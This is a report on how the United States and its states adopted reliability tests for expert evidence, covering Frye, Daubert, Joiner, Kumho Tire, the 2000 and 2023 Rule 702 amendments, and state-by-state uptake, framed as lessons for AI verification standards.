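# Reliability tests for expert evidence: why reform spread in some countries, stalled in others, and what this suggests for AI verification standards

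## What is a reliability test for expert evidence, and what counts as adopting one?

Expert evidence is opinion that a person with specialised knowledge gives to a court. Ordinary witnesses may report only what they saw, heard or did. An expert may also tell the court what the facts mean, for example whether a drug can cause a birth defect or whether two fingerprints come from the same finger. Courts throughout the common law world, the legal systems that grew out of English law, accept such opinions but disagree about whether a judge should first check that the expert's method works. A reliability test is a rule that requires this check. It makes expert evidence admissible, meaning that the court may hear and use it, only if the method, the data and the way the expert applied the method are sound enough.

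The modern debate began in 1993, when the US Supreme Court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that the federal rules of evidence contain a reliability test. Canadian courts later built a test of their own. In England and Wales, the Law Commission, a public body that studies the law and recommends changes, drafted a bill to create one, but it never became law. Australian courts declined to read a test into their evidence statutes, and India still has no such test. People who write verification standards for AI now face a similar choice. These standards require a developer, or often someone independent of the developer, to check claims about a system's performance or safety by a stated method. The people who rely on the result usually cannot judge the method on their own.

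### Who decides what

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder appeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., the defence stated the usual rule that skilled witnesses may give opinions where "inexperienced persons are unlikely to prove capable of forming a correct judgment". But jurors who need an expert because they cannot judge the subject may also be unable to judge the expert.

In common law trials, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, and the jury, or a judge sitting alone, decides its weight, which is how much it counts. If reliability is treated as a matter of weight, the jury hears an expert opinion based on a doubtful method, along with any doubts the other side manages to raise. When reliability is instead a condition of admissibility, the judge acts as what American courts call a gatekeeper and keeps such an opinion from the jury.

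Some people would leave reliability to the jury because trials already check a witness's qualifications and allow cross-examination and opposing experts. These safeguards work well against a careless or dishonest witness, but much less well against a competent, sincere one whose method is bad.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) illustrates the problem with judging experts by their qualifications alone. A tire on a minivan blew out, one passenger died, and the family sued the tire's maker. Their expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and ten years at Michelin. The trial judge did not doubt his credentials, and a check on those alone would have admitted his testimony. Carlson looked at and felt the tire for four signs that the owner had underinflated or overloaded it. If he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect. This tire was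 bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures and showed some trace of all four signs, but he judged the traces insignificant. He could not say whether it had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. No other expert in the record used his two-sign rule, and no paper in the record validated it.

Cross-examination depends on what the cross-examiner can find. If nobody has measured how often a method fails, the cross-examiner has no error rate to raise, and the witness can truthfully say he knows of no mistakes. An opposing expert may come from the same field and share its assumptions, and many defendants cannot afford one. Even if a second examiner reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence, this mostly shows that the method is repeatable. The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for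 American judges, points out that repeatability is different from accuracy.

### Credentials, acceptance, reliability

The least demanding kind of test for admitting an expert's opinion requires only that the court needs help with the subject and that the witness has enough training or experience in it. The defence in *Frye* relied on essentially this rule. Its expert had given the accused a "systolic blood pressure deception test", a forerunner of the polygraph, based on the theory that telling the truth takes no effort while lying takes an effort that raises blood pressure. The trial judge refused to hear the results or to let the expert run the test in front of the jury.

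The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal and added that the principle behind an expert's opinion must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The judges cited no authority for this condition and barely explained it, yet it became the dominant American test for novel scientific evidence for seventy years. It appeals to judges without scientific training because they can in effect count heads. But it keeps out sound new methods until the field accepts them, and it offers little protection against a field whose members all accept something false. The U.S. Supreme Court later made the second point, observing that general acceptance among astrologers would not help show that astrology is reliable. The result also depends heavily on how the judge defines the field, since bite-mark examiners may accept bite-mark comparison when statisticians do not.

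*Daubert* replaced this test in the federal courts. Families alleged that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects, and the trial judge excluded their causation expert because other scientists did not generally accept the expert's methods (animal studies, chemical structure analysis and a reanalysis of epidemiological data) as ways of establishing cause. The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center, in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), set out what the Supreme Court did next. It found no trace of general acceptance in Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, which dates from 1975. It held instead that the rule's demand for scientific "knowledge" obliges the judge to find that the evidence is more likely than not reliable. It suggested five things to consider:

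- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- how far the relevant scientists accept it

General acceptance remains one of several factors, none of which is decisive. The families still lost when the case returned to the lower court, because their experts had done the research for the lawsuit, had not published it and could not point to any outside source that supported their approach.

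The tests can't be ranked from lax to strict, because *Daubert* is easier than *Frye* on a new method with good data behind it and harder on an old method that is widely used but untested. Fridman and Janoe (1999), in *An Overview Of Differing Approaches To Judicial Gatekeeping In The United States*, noted that Florida's Supreme Court kept the *Frye* test because it thought *Daubert* too lenient, and they replied that *Daubert* also gives a judge more grounds for excluding evidence.

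Two further cases settled how the test works. The first was the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker with lung cancer, blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the transformer fluid he worked with. His experts cited studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses of PCBs developed a different cancer. They also cited four studies of people. In two, the researchers would not link PCBs to the excess lung cancer deaths. A third did not mention PCBs, and the subjects of the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

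Justice Stevens objected that *Daubert* had told judges to examine methods and leave conclusions to the jury. Joiner's experts had used an acceptable method, weighing all the studies together, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risk. The trial judge had instead rejected the studies one at a time. Stevens had a fair point about how scientists reason. But the majority's rule, unlike his, lets judges exclude an expert who names a respectable method and then reaches a conclusion the method does not support.

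*Joiner* also held that appeal courts may overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence only for abuse of discretion, a deferential standard. Justice Stevens noted that the Court had not ruled that admitting the same testimony would have been wrong. Two judges can therefore rule in opposite directions on similar evidence, and both rulings can be upheld on appeal.

*Kumho Tire*, the second case, extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Carlson's opinion and said that an expert must use in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as a practitioner in the field. Judges may choose which *Daubert* factors suit the case, but Justice Scalia added in a separate opinion that they may not abandon the duty to test reliability. Amendments to Rule 702 added the test to the rule in 2000 and reinforced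 it in 2023.

A standing objection to reliability tests is that judges may not be equipped to apply them. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in *Daubert* that the majority was asking judges to become "amateur scientists", and Fridman and Janoe conceded that in many cases a trial judge is hardly better placed than the jury to assess scientific credibility. Justice Breyer answered in *Joiner* that judges can get help, for instance by questioning experts before trial or appointing their own. A judge can also ask whether anyone has tested the method, which requires less scientific knowledge than deciding whether the expert is right.

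### Why the error rate matters

Suppose that a trace from a crime scene came from one of 1,000 people, all equally likely to be the source, and an examiner compares it with all of them. She always matches the true source, but she also wrongly matches 1% of the innocent people. She then declares about ten false matches and one true match, so about 9% of her matches are correct. If her false-match rate is 0.1%, she declares about one false match, and about half of her matches are correct.

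For *N* equally likely candidates and a false-match rate *f*, the chance that a match is right is 1 / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *f*). The size of the pool matters as much as the error rate. If other evidence has already cut the candidates to ten, a match with a 1% false-match rate is right about 92% of the time. No single error rate is therefore good enough for every case. So a judge who knows the rate might reasonably admit the evidence and make sure the jury hears the figure.

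An examiner who falsely matches 1% of samples from different sources may have the same training and confidence as one who falsely matches 0.1%. They give the same testimony, so a judge who does not know their error rates cannot tell them apart. Their past cases will not reveal the difference either, because examiners seldom learn for certain who the true source was. A validation study can reveal it by running the method on samples with known answers and counting the errors. The study has to be fairly large. An examiner who makes no false matches in 300 comparisons of samples from different sources has shown, with about 95% confidence, that her rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 comparisons without a false match.

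Prosecutors have resisted the idea that every method needs such a study. According to a guide from the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center, the National District Attorneys Association suggested in 2016 that methods based on experience do not require validation studies, after a council of scientific advisers to the US president had criticised several forensic methods. The advisers replied that it was unclear how else anyone could test whether such a method was valid. The example above supports the advisers, since an examiner cannot learn which of the two rates is hers from experience without known answers. The guide also cites research by Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell on twenty years of fingerprint proficiency tests, which found surprisingly high rates of false identifications and concluded that credentials and experience are often poor stand-ins for proficiency.

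### Uptake on paper and uptake in practice

A country or state can adopt a reliability test on paper or in practice. Uptake on paper means that a statute, rule or leading judgment states the test. Uptake in practice means that courts apply the test, so that they exclude unreliable evidence or experts improve their evidence.

Uptake on paper is easier to establish than uptake in practice, although the wording of a rule can mislead. In the 1990s Florida's rule on expert testimony was nearly identical to the federal one, but its courts kept the *Frye* test. New Jersey's rule still has the original federal wording of 1975, which does not mention reliability. Yet the state's supreme court adopted the *Daubert* factors for civil cases in 2018 and a similar standard for criminal cases in 2023, while declining to call New Jersey a "Daubert jurisdiction". Comparing only the texts would misclassify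 both states, so the comparison has to include the leading judgments.

It takes more evidence to show that courts apply a test in practice. Signs include hearings where judges examine a method, rulings that exclude an opinion or limit what the expert may claim, a change in the exclusion rate after a test is introduced, and new validation studies in fields that courts have challenged. The New Jersey Supreme Court Committee on the Rules of Evidence's *2026 Mid-Cycle Report* (2026) gives examples of trial courts failing to examine reliability properly. In two civil cases, one of them over asbestos, appeal judges found that the trial court had admitted expert testimony without a hearing on its reliability. In a criminal case, *State v. Lee* (2025), the trial judge had relied on the long acceptance of fingerprint evidence and never considered the defendant's challenge to the method.

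Committee members disagreed about what these cases meant. Some thought they were outliers that the appeal courts had corrected. A representative of the public defender's office replied that nobody knows the extent of the problem, because defendants who plead guilty after a bad ruling seldom appeal it. One judge added that lawyers often fail to raise the issue properly at trial and then argue it at length on appeal. All three could be right, so reported appeals are a poor sample of what trial courts do. Exclusion rates are also hard to interpret, because a low rate may mean that judges admit evidence without scrutiny or that lawyers have stopped offering weak experts.

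### Why these five countries

The United States, England and Wales, Canada, Australia and India share a basic form of trial that comes from English law. Opposing parties call the witnesses, expert testimony is an exception to the rule against opinion evidence, and whether evidence is admissible is a separate question from how much weight it deserves. A judge in any of the five would understand the question in *Daubert*, which was when expert evidence is reliable enough to admit, and lawyers in the other four have been able to read the US Supreme Court's answer since 1993.

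The five jurisdictions differ in ways that could plausibly have affected what they did with a reliability test. American juries decide many civil cases as well as criminal ones. In England and Wales, Canada and Australia, juries sit mainly in serious criminal trials. India has almost abolished juries, so an Indian judge who excludes an expert's opinion is usually the person who would have weighed it. Each American state writes its own evidence law. Canada is also a federation, but its Supreme Court hears appeals from every province and can change the law nationwide in one judgment. Several Australian jurisdictions share a nearly uniform evidence statute while others do not, and India has a national one. Committees of judges and lawyers draft the American federal rules, judges made most of Canada's law on experts, and legislatures wrote the main evidence statutes in Australia and India. In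 England and Wales, Parliament shares the work with the courts and a committee that writes procedural rules.

Five countries are too few to isolate the effect of any one of these differences. The fifty American states provide further evidence because they share a legal culture and a national supreme court but chose different tests.

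## How did the United States get its federal test, and why was the rule rewritten in 2000 and 2023?

*Daubert* grew out of mass injury lawsuits. From the 1970s thousands of Americans sued the makers of drugs, chemicals and medical devices, and many of their cases depended on whether the product could cause that kind of injury at all, a question lawyers call general causation. The Bendectin cases were among the best known. Merrell Dow's expert in *Daubert* had reviewed more than thirty published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' experts disagreed, and juries in some other Bendectin cases had believed similar experts.

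Business groups and their allies built a campaign on such cases. Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, popularised the phrase "junk science" in his 1991 book *Galileo's Revenge*, which accused courts of awarding damages on theories that scientists rejected. That year, a White House council under Vice President Dan Quayle proposed that courts hear only experts whose theories were widely accepted. Plaintiffs' lawyers replied that Huber had based his argument on anecdotes.

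Merrell Dow wanted the Supreme Court to keep the general acceptance test. The Court instead gave trial judges a duty to check reliability, but the way it reached that result caused trouble later. Rule 702 then said only that a qualified expert may testify if specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury. The majority read a reliability requirement into the word "knowledge". It took the judge's role from Rule 104(a), under which the court decides whether evidence is admissible, and the standard of proof from *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), which did not involve expert evidence. *Bourjaily* requires a judge to find the facts on which admissibility depends by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. A trial judge who read only Rule 702 would not have seen any of these requirements.

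In 1995 the House of Representatives passed a bill to write a reliability test into Rule 702, but the Senate never passed it. The judiciary's rulemakers amended the rule to include one in 2000. According to the Federal Circuit's *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), the amendment added requirements for sufficient facts or data, reliable principles and methods, and a reliable application of them to the case. The drafters' accompanying note said that two experts could use competing methods from the same field and both be admissible.

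### How a federal rule becomes law

A 1934 statute lets the Supreme Court make procedural rules for the federal courts. Work on the evidence rules starts in an advisory committee. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) lists nine members at the committee's May meeting: five judges, two lawyers, a federal public defender and a Justice Department lawyer. A law professor, called the reporter, prepares the drafts.

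The advisory committee asks the Standing Committee for permission to publish a draft, on which anyone may comment. The advisory committee then revises the draft and votes. If it still wants the change, the text goes to the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference (the federal courts' policy-making body) and the Supreme Court in turn. If the Court approves the rule, it sends it to Congress by 1 May. The rule takes effect on 1 December unless Congress passes a law to stop it.

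A pending amendment on using a witness's past convictions shows how long it takes to amend the federal evidence rules. The Standing Committee approved it for public comment in June 2025. It received fifteen comments, and the advisory committee backed it 7 to 2 in May 2026. It cannot take effect before December 2027.

Under this process, a new evidence rule takes effect unless opponents who lost in the committees can get Congress to pass a statute against it. Supporters therefore don't need a sponsor, time on the legislative calendar or a majority in either chamber. The rule also needs no budget, because it creates no agency. Judges apply it in cases they would hear anyway, and the parties pay for their own experts and lawyers.

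Congress sometimes steps in. In 1973 it blocked the Supreme Court's first draft of the evidence rules, and in 1975 it enacted its own version. The committees can also stop a proposal themselves. In May 2026 the advisory committee halted, for now, proposed Rule 707 on evidence produced by AI.

### How judges drifted from the rule

After 2000, Rule 702 required expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and a reliable application of the method, but many judges let the jury decide whether testimony met these requirements. Defence lawyers complained the loudest, but the judges who write the rules also objected. Furman's report says that many courts and litigants had treated the requirements as questions of weight for the jury, partly because the rule did not state a standard of proof.

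Rule 104 has two parts with different standards, and some courts mixed them up. Under part (a), the judge must personally find that a requirement is probably met. Part (b), meant for evidence whose relevance depends on another fact, requires only that a jury could reasonably find that fact. If a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that an expert had enough data, the judge must exclude the opinion under (a) but let the jury hear it under (b) if a reasonable juror could find that the expert had enough.

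Older precedents had the same effect. *Amended Rule 702 in 2025* (Mickus, 2025) traces the statement that an expert's factual basis affects the credibility or weight of the testimony, not its admissibility, to a Fifth Circuit case of 1987, an Eighth Circuit case of 1988 and a Tenth Circuit case of 1991. (The circuits are the federal appeal courts, and most of them bind the trial courts of one region.) All three cases predate *Daubert*, so "drift" is a little misleading, since these courts had never dropped their earlier rule. Judges could also defend that rule by quoting *Daubert* itself, which calls cross-examination and contrary evidence the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". They could cite the sentence without first asking whether the evidence was admissible. The committee's note of 2000 also remarked that rejecting expert testimony was the exception rather than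 the rule, and some courts treated this as a presumption.

### The 2023 wording

The amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 requires the proponent, the side offering the expert, to demonstrate "to the court" that the testimony "more likely than not" meets each requirement. The first phrase makes clear that the judge decides, and the second writes the *Bourjaily* standard into the rule.

The other change concerns the last requirement. The old text required the expert to have reliably applied the method, while the new text requires that the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of it. The new wording is aimed at experts who apply a method properly but claim more than it can support, such as an examiner who compares two fingerprints competently and then tells the jury that a mistake is impossible.

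The committee's reason was that many courts had treated the sufficiency of an expert's basis and the application of the method as questions of weight, and it wrote that "these rulings are an incorrect application of Rules 702 and 104(a)". It also said it was imposing no new procedures. The proponent has to show that the opinion is probably reliable, which is a lower standard than showing that it is probably correct, so opposing experts can both meet it.

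During the comment period, plaintiffs' lawyers objected to the draft, which used the phrase "preponderance of the evidence". Some feared judges would take this to mean that experts could rely only on evidence admissible at trial. The committee switched to "more likely than not", which sets the same standard without implying that limit.

### What the appeal courts have done since

Most of the ongoing commentary on the amendment comes from lawyers who defend companies. Lee Mickus, for example, co-chairs the Rule 702 committee of Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns for strict application of the rule and files briefs in the leading appeals. In early 2026, Mickus, Gray and colleagues counted ten of the thirteen circuits as "arguably" part of a consensus behind the amendment (*Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*). The summaries are useful, but some do not match the judgments closely.

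*EcoFactor* is the case they cite most. EcoFactor, which owns a patent on smart thermostats, sued Google, and its damages expert told the jury that three other companies had agreed to pay a certain royalty per unit. The licences stated only that EcoFactor believed the rate was reasonable, and two of them stated that the lump sum paid "is not based upon sales and does not reflect or constitute a royalty". EcoFactor's chief executive said the sums came from that rate, but he had never seen the companies' sales figures. The trial judge admitted the expert's testimony without giving reasons, and the jury awarded about $20 million. In May 2025 the full Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ordered a new trial on damages. Two of the ten participating judges dissented on that point.

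The court applied the 2011 text of the rule, although Lawyers for Civil Justice's *New rule 702 decisions, legislation improve expert evidence standards* reported that it had applied the amended version. The judgment cites the 2023 note in support and says in a footnote that the amendment "did not substantively change the relevant standard". The holding is also narrower than it sounds, because the majority treated the licences as contracts with one clear meaning, which left no conflicting evidence to weigh. Judge Reyna complained in dissent that the court had decided a point of contract law and avoided the real question of how much discretion trial judges have over disputed facts. Google's supporters included company lawyers and the law professors who filed *Brief of Amici Curiae 14 Patent and Evidence Law Professors* (Lemley, Malone and Srejovic, 2025).

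Three regional appeals courts that used to be lenient have moved further towards strict review. Mickus reports that the Fifth and Eighth Circuits now accept a weak factual basis as a reason to exclude expert evidence. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025) the Ninth Circuit, which had often spoken of a "liberal thrust" towards admission, said that there is no presumption in favour of admission. But Mickus also reports that none of these courts expressly overruled its older cases. Trial judges can therefore choose between two lines of authority, and in 2024 judges in Missouri and Arkansas were still following the older one.

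The Fourth Circuit is the court defence lawyers most often accuse of resisting the 2023 amendment. In *Sommerville v. Union Carbide* (August 2025), a class action over chemical exposure in West Virginia, the trial judge had excluded an expert who modelled how much of the chemical reached residents. The appeal court reversed by two votes to one, saying that questions about the facts behind his opinion affected its weight, not its admissibility. Mickus wrote that the majority had "entirely overlooked" the amendment's purpose. His 2025 survey omitted a footnote, quoted in his 2026 update with colleagues, in which the majority said that judges may still exclude opinions that lack sufficient support, but not because they disagree with an expert's choice of data or think the conclusion wrong.

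That qualification makes *Sommerville* easier to reconcile with the rule, but it has had little visible effect. Trial judges in Maryland and South Carolina soon cited the case when they refused to examine an expert's factual basis. The full Fourth Circuit declined to rehear the case in November 2025, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted, and the companies took it to the Supreme Court.

Their petition alleged that the First and Fourth Circuits always treat such challenges as matters of weight, while five other circuits do not. Mickus and Andrews (2026), in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, urged the Court to take the case, though only weeks earlier Mickus and his colleagues had counted the Fourth Circuit as a borderline member of the consensus. Lawyers have reason to stress the split when asking the Supreme Court to step in, and the agreement when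 addressing trial judges. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp* (2026), the Court declined to hear the case on 26 May 2026, which does not settle who was right.

The largest setback for strict gatekeeping came in July 2026, when the Second Circuit decided *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026). Families claimed that acetaminophen (paracetamol) taken in pregnancy had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children. The trial judge excluded all five of their experts on general causation, which ended about 550 cases. The appeal court reinstated three of the experts and upheld the exclusion of the other two.

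The panel's full opinion is on FindLaw as *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*. The main expert, Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health, had used the Bradford Hill criteria, a list of considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal, such as its strength and its consistency across studies. The trial judge faulted him for analysing autism and ADHD together and for relying on studies that did not record exact doses, but the panel found that scientists outside the courtroom do both. The judge also objected that the biological mechanism is unknown, but the criteria require only a plausible one.

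One of the two experts who stayed excluded had gone through the same criteria without explaining how he weighed them against each other. The other, Stan Louie, said that 28 days of use doubled the risk. His studies had compared women who did not take the drug with women who took it for about four weeks or longer, some perhaps for the whole pregnancy. The doubling was an average over the second group, so it could not show the risk at 28 days.

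Defence lawyers reacted angrily. Hollingsworth LLP (2026) said that the panel had bypassed the rigorous evaluation Rule 702 requires, and announced a brief supporting the petition by Kenvue, the maker of Tylenol, for a rehearing by the full court. That charge is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Louie. The Drug & Device Law Blog's *Second Circuit Disappoints With Big Reversal* (2026) complained instead about the burden of proof, which is a stronger objection. The panel quoted the new wording in full, but most of the judgment is about the trial judge's criticisms, and much less is about what the plaintiffs had shown.

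The defence could also point to *Joiner*, where the Supreme Court deferred to a trial judge who had excluded experts for going beyond what their studies supported. No study had established that acetaminophen causes either condition. The *Rutledge* panel answered that studies with different flaws can together support a conclusion that none supports alone. Justice Stevens made a similar argument when he disagreed with the majority in *Joiner*.

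Other courts still exclude experts. Later in July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the exclusion of general causation experts in two toxic waste cases, according to Mealey's *11th Circuit Affirms Exclusion Of General Causation Experts In Toxic Exposure Cases* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* recounts that one of the court's judges, Adalberto Jordan, had called the line between gatekeeper and decision-maker "unintelligible" during argument in another case.

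### The jury objection

The plaintiffs' deeper objection is constitutional. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most federal civil cases for damages, and EcoFactor (2025) argued that a judge who assesses the credibility of the evidence behind an expert's opinion takes over the jury's work. The Federal Circuit replied that whether an expert had sufficient facts is a question of admissibility, which has always belonged to the judge. That answer is convincing when a contract contradicts the expert, but weaker when competent scientists read the same studies differently, because a judge who calls one reading unsupported may simply prefer the other. *Rutledge* tries to mark that boundary by asking whether experts in the field reason the same way outside court.

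The objection also has a practical side. A plaintiff in a drug or chemical case must prove causation, which normally requires an expert, so excluding the expert ends the case. A defendant who loses an expert can still win if the plaintiff's proof falls short. The same standard therefore puts more at risk for injured plaintiffs than for the companies they sue, which helps explain why the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' organisation, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed briefs on opposite sides in *Rutledge*. Defence lawyers can fairly reply that anyone who asks a court to order payment should have to show that the science behind the claim is sound. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden of proof, so the same rule ought to help the accused.

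## Why did some American states adopt the test while others refused it or took only part?

*Daubert* interpreted a federal rule, so it bound only the federal courts. Each state could copy the test, ignore it or adopt parts of it. Most states had already modelled their evidence rules on the federal ones, and many had copied the 1975 sentence on expert testimony almost word for word. Their later choices are the nearest thing to an experiment on why a legal system adopts a reliability test, though a rough one, because nobody assigned the tests at random and the states watched one another.

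### The first ten years

Bohan and Keierleber (2004), in *Ten Years After Daubert*, counted nine states that adopted the test within a year, fifteen within three years and twenty-seven, in some form, by July 2003. Adoption slowed from 18% of the states in the first year to about 8% of the remaining states a year over the next two years, and then to about 6% a year until 2003. The 2003 count includes states that applied the test to only some kinds of testimony, so adoption of the full test may have slowed more sharply.

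Early adopters usually reasoned that their state's evidence rule matched the federal one and so should mean the same thing. *The Daubert Trilogy in the States* (Bernstein and Jackson, 2004) quotes the high courts of Louisiana, Massachusetts and New Mexico making this argument. Some courts in general acceptance states, such as West Virginia's, switched because they thought *Daubert* was more permissive. Courts in California and Pennsylvania kept general acceptance for the same reason.

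The U.S. Supreme Court was still developing the test while states were deciding whether to adopt it. Some states had adopted *Daubert* as a liberal reform, then had to consider a stricter version after *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire* widened the judge's task. Bernstein and Jackson found that only nine of the twenty-seven states had accepted all three decisions by 2003. Six had accepted *Daubert* and *Kumho Tire* but not all of *Joiner*, seven had accepted *Daubert* without extending it to all experts, and five used *Daubert* as helpful guidance for a test of their own.

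In many of these states the later questions had not come up, but several courts refused outright. West Virginia's high court declined to apply the test to non-scientific experts. Oregon's held that a judge may examine an expert's general method but not the reasoning that follows from it. New Hampshire's rejected part of *Joiner*'s rule that appeal courts must defer to the trial judge. In a case about a roadside eye test for drunkenness, it reasoned that the test's reliability does not change from one trial to the next, so appeal judges should decide the question themselves. That is a good way to deal with two judges ruling in opposite directions on the same method.

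### Where the states stand now

The New Jersey Supreme Court Committee on the Rules of Evidence attached a survey of all fifty states to its March 2026 report. The survey compared only the wording of each state's rule or statute. Eighteen states had the 2011 or 2023 federal wording, three had the 2000 wording, eighteen had something close to the 1975 original, and eleven had their own standard.

The committee's classification needs four changes. The committee put Kentucky under the 2000 wording, but the Kentucky text it printed contains the 2023 standard of proof. Kansas, South Dakota and Wisconsin adopted the 2023 wording in 2026. *Comment on Mid-Year Report of the Committee on Rules of Evidence* (Goldberg, 2026), a letter from a defence lawyer, documents each adoption with the state's order or act. With those changes, the fifty states divide as follows.

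| Wording of the state's rule | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Federal wording of 2023 (reliability requirements and a stated standard of proof) | Arizona, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Wisconsin | 9 |
| Federal wording of 2000 or 2011 (reliability requirements only) | Alabama, Delaware, Florida, Georgia, Massachusetts, Mississippi, Missouri, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Vermont, West Virginia, Wyoming | 12 |
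| Federal wording of 1975 (no mention of reliability) | Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Maine, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia, Washington | 18 |
| Own standard | California, Connecticut, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Maryland, Minnesota, New Mexico, New York, Pennsylvania, Utah | 11 |

The table is a poor guide to the law that judges apply. Texas and Nebraska have the 1975 wording, but their high courts adopted *Daubert* in their rulings. Washington has the same wording and keeps the general acceptance test. States with the newer text also differ. Alabama applies the reliability requirements only to scientific evidence, and West Virginia only to novel scientific evidence. Utah's rule requires reliable methods but treats general acceptance as enough to prove reliability. Connecticut adopted *Daubert*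 through a court ruling, but NCJI's *Evidence Standards by State* (2024), a survey that includes case law, notes that judges there usually look no further into reliability once a method is found to be generally accepted.

Five or six states still use the general acceptance test, depending on whether California is counted. The committee's survey lists California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington. LexVisio's *The States of Daubert after Florida*, from a commercial directory of expert witnesses, omits California, whose supreme court told judges in 2012 to screen expert opinion in general but kept general acceptance for new scientific techniques. In 2004, Bernstein and Jackson listed sixteen states that used the test, including Mississippi, which had just changed its rule. Nine of the sixteen now have some form of reliability test.

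Estimates of how many states have adopted *Daubert* differ mostly because they define adoption differently. One commentator said in 1998 that thirty-three states had adopted it "in essence", a figure that Bernstein and Jackson thought included every state without a general acceptance test. LexVisio counted forty-two in 2019 by including any "substantially similar" standard, and it classed more than a dozen of those as modified versions. Only nine states have the current federal wording.

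### Statute, rule or judgment

Georgia adopted the test by statute. Its courts had relied on a 1982 decision under which scientific evidence had only to rest on the laws of nature. The current statute sets out the federal requirements and allows judges to draw on *Daubert*, *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire*. Unusually for an evidence rule, it also states that the legislature does not want Georgia's courts to "be viewed as open to expert evidence" that other states would exclude. The lawmakers evidently worried that a lenient state attracts lawsuits, and that worry gives a state reason to tighten its rule whenever others do.

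Wisconsin made a larger change, also through legislation. Bernstein and Jackson wrote in 2004 that its courts required only that experts be qualified. The legislature imposed the federal test in 2011. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 459* (2025), senators introduced an update to the test in October 2025, a committee backed it 8 to 0 in November, and it was law by March 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice reported that Oklahoma's 2025 statute also passed both houses by wide margins. Oklahoma's courts had already applied *Daubert* for about two decades, so the statute mainly changed the wording.

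Michigan and Ohio made the change through court rules. Michigan's supreme court adopted the federal approach in 2004 and issued an order adopting the 2023 text in March 2024. Ohio adopted the federal standard of proof in July 2024 but kept requirements of its own. When an expert in Ohio reports the result of a test or experiment, the underlying theory must be objectively verifiable, the design must implement the theory reliably, and whoever ran the test must have done so in a way that yields an accurate result. Ohio's text is arguably more useful to a judge than the federal one because it separates three ways a test can fail.

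In *Rochkind v. Stevenson* (2020), Maryland's highest court replaced the general acceptance test with *Daubert* but left the text of the state's rule unchanged, which is why the New Jersey survey lists Maryland as not having adopted the federal rule. Delaware's supreme court similarly endorsed the 2023 federal amendment in 2025, although the state's own rule still has the older wording.

A court can adopt the test once it has a suitable case and a majority of its judges agree, which helps explain why nine states could act within a year of *Daubert*. Judges can also later narrow a test adopted this way, as the courts of Oregon and West Virginia did. Legislatures adopted the test later, in Wisconsin in 2011, Florida in 2013, Kansas in 2014 and Missouri in 2017.

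### Florida, 2013 to 2019

In Florida the legislature writes the evidence code, but the state constitution gives the supreme court power over procedure, and the court may refuse to adopt a change to the code as a procedural rule. In 2013 the legislature replaced general acceptance with the federal requirements, and in 2017 the court declined to adopt the change. Opponents had raised "grave constitutional concerns", including that the test would deny people access to the courts. That objection makes sense only if the test is strict, yet in the 1990s the same court had rejected *Daubert* as too lenient.

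Three justices retired, and their replacements took office in January 2019. On 23 May the court adopted the legislature's text. Bexis, a defence lawyer who writes for the Drug & Device Law Blog, notes that the new majority followed the 2017 dissent. The court said the constitutional concerns "appear unfounded" but left room for a later challenge in a particular case. Justice Labarga dissented because he thought general acceptance was the better test. Justice Luck objected that the court had skipped its usual process, in which state bar committees study a proposed rule and members of the public comment on it.

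The legislature's text was the same in 2017 and 2019, so the replacement of three justices is the obvious explanation for the reversal. This suggests that when a state adopts the test may have little to do with the test's merits. Supporters of the test could fairly argue that the elected legislature had chosen it six years earlier and that the court was the obstacle.

### New Jersey, 2000 to 2026

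New Jersey has accepted most of the substance of the federal test but has repeatedly refused to adopt its wording. The state's own test, from *State v. Kelly* (1984), required a subject beyond the average juror's knowledge, a field advanced enough for its experts to be reliable, and a witness with enough expertise. In 1991, two years before *Daubert*, the state's supreme court relaxed the general acceptance requirement in lawsuits over toxic substances, letting plaintiffs rely on a new theory if its methodology was sound. In 2002 it extended this to other injury cases but said it was not adopting the *Daubert* factors.

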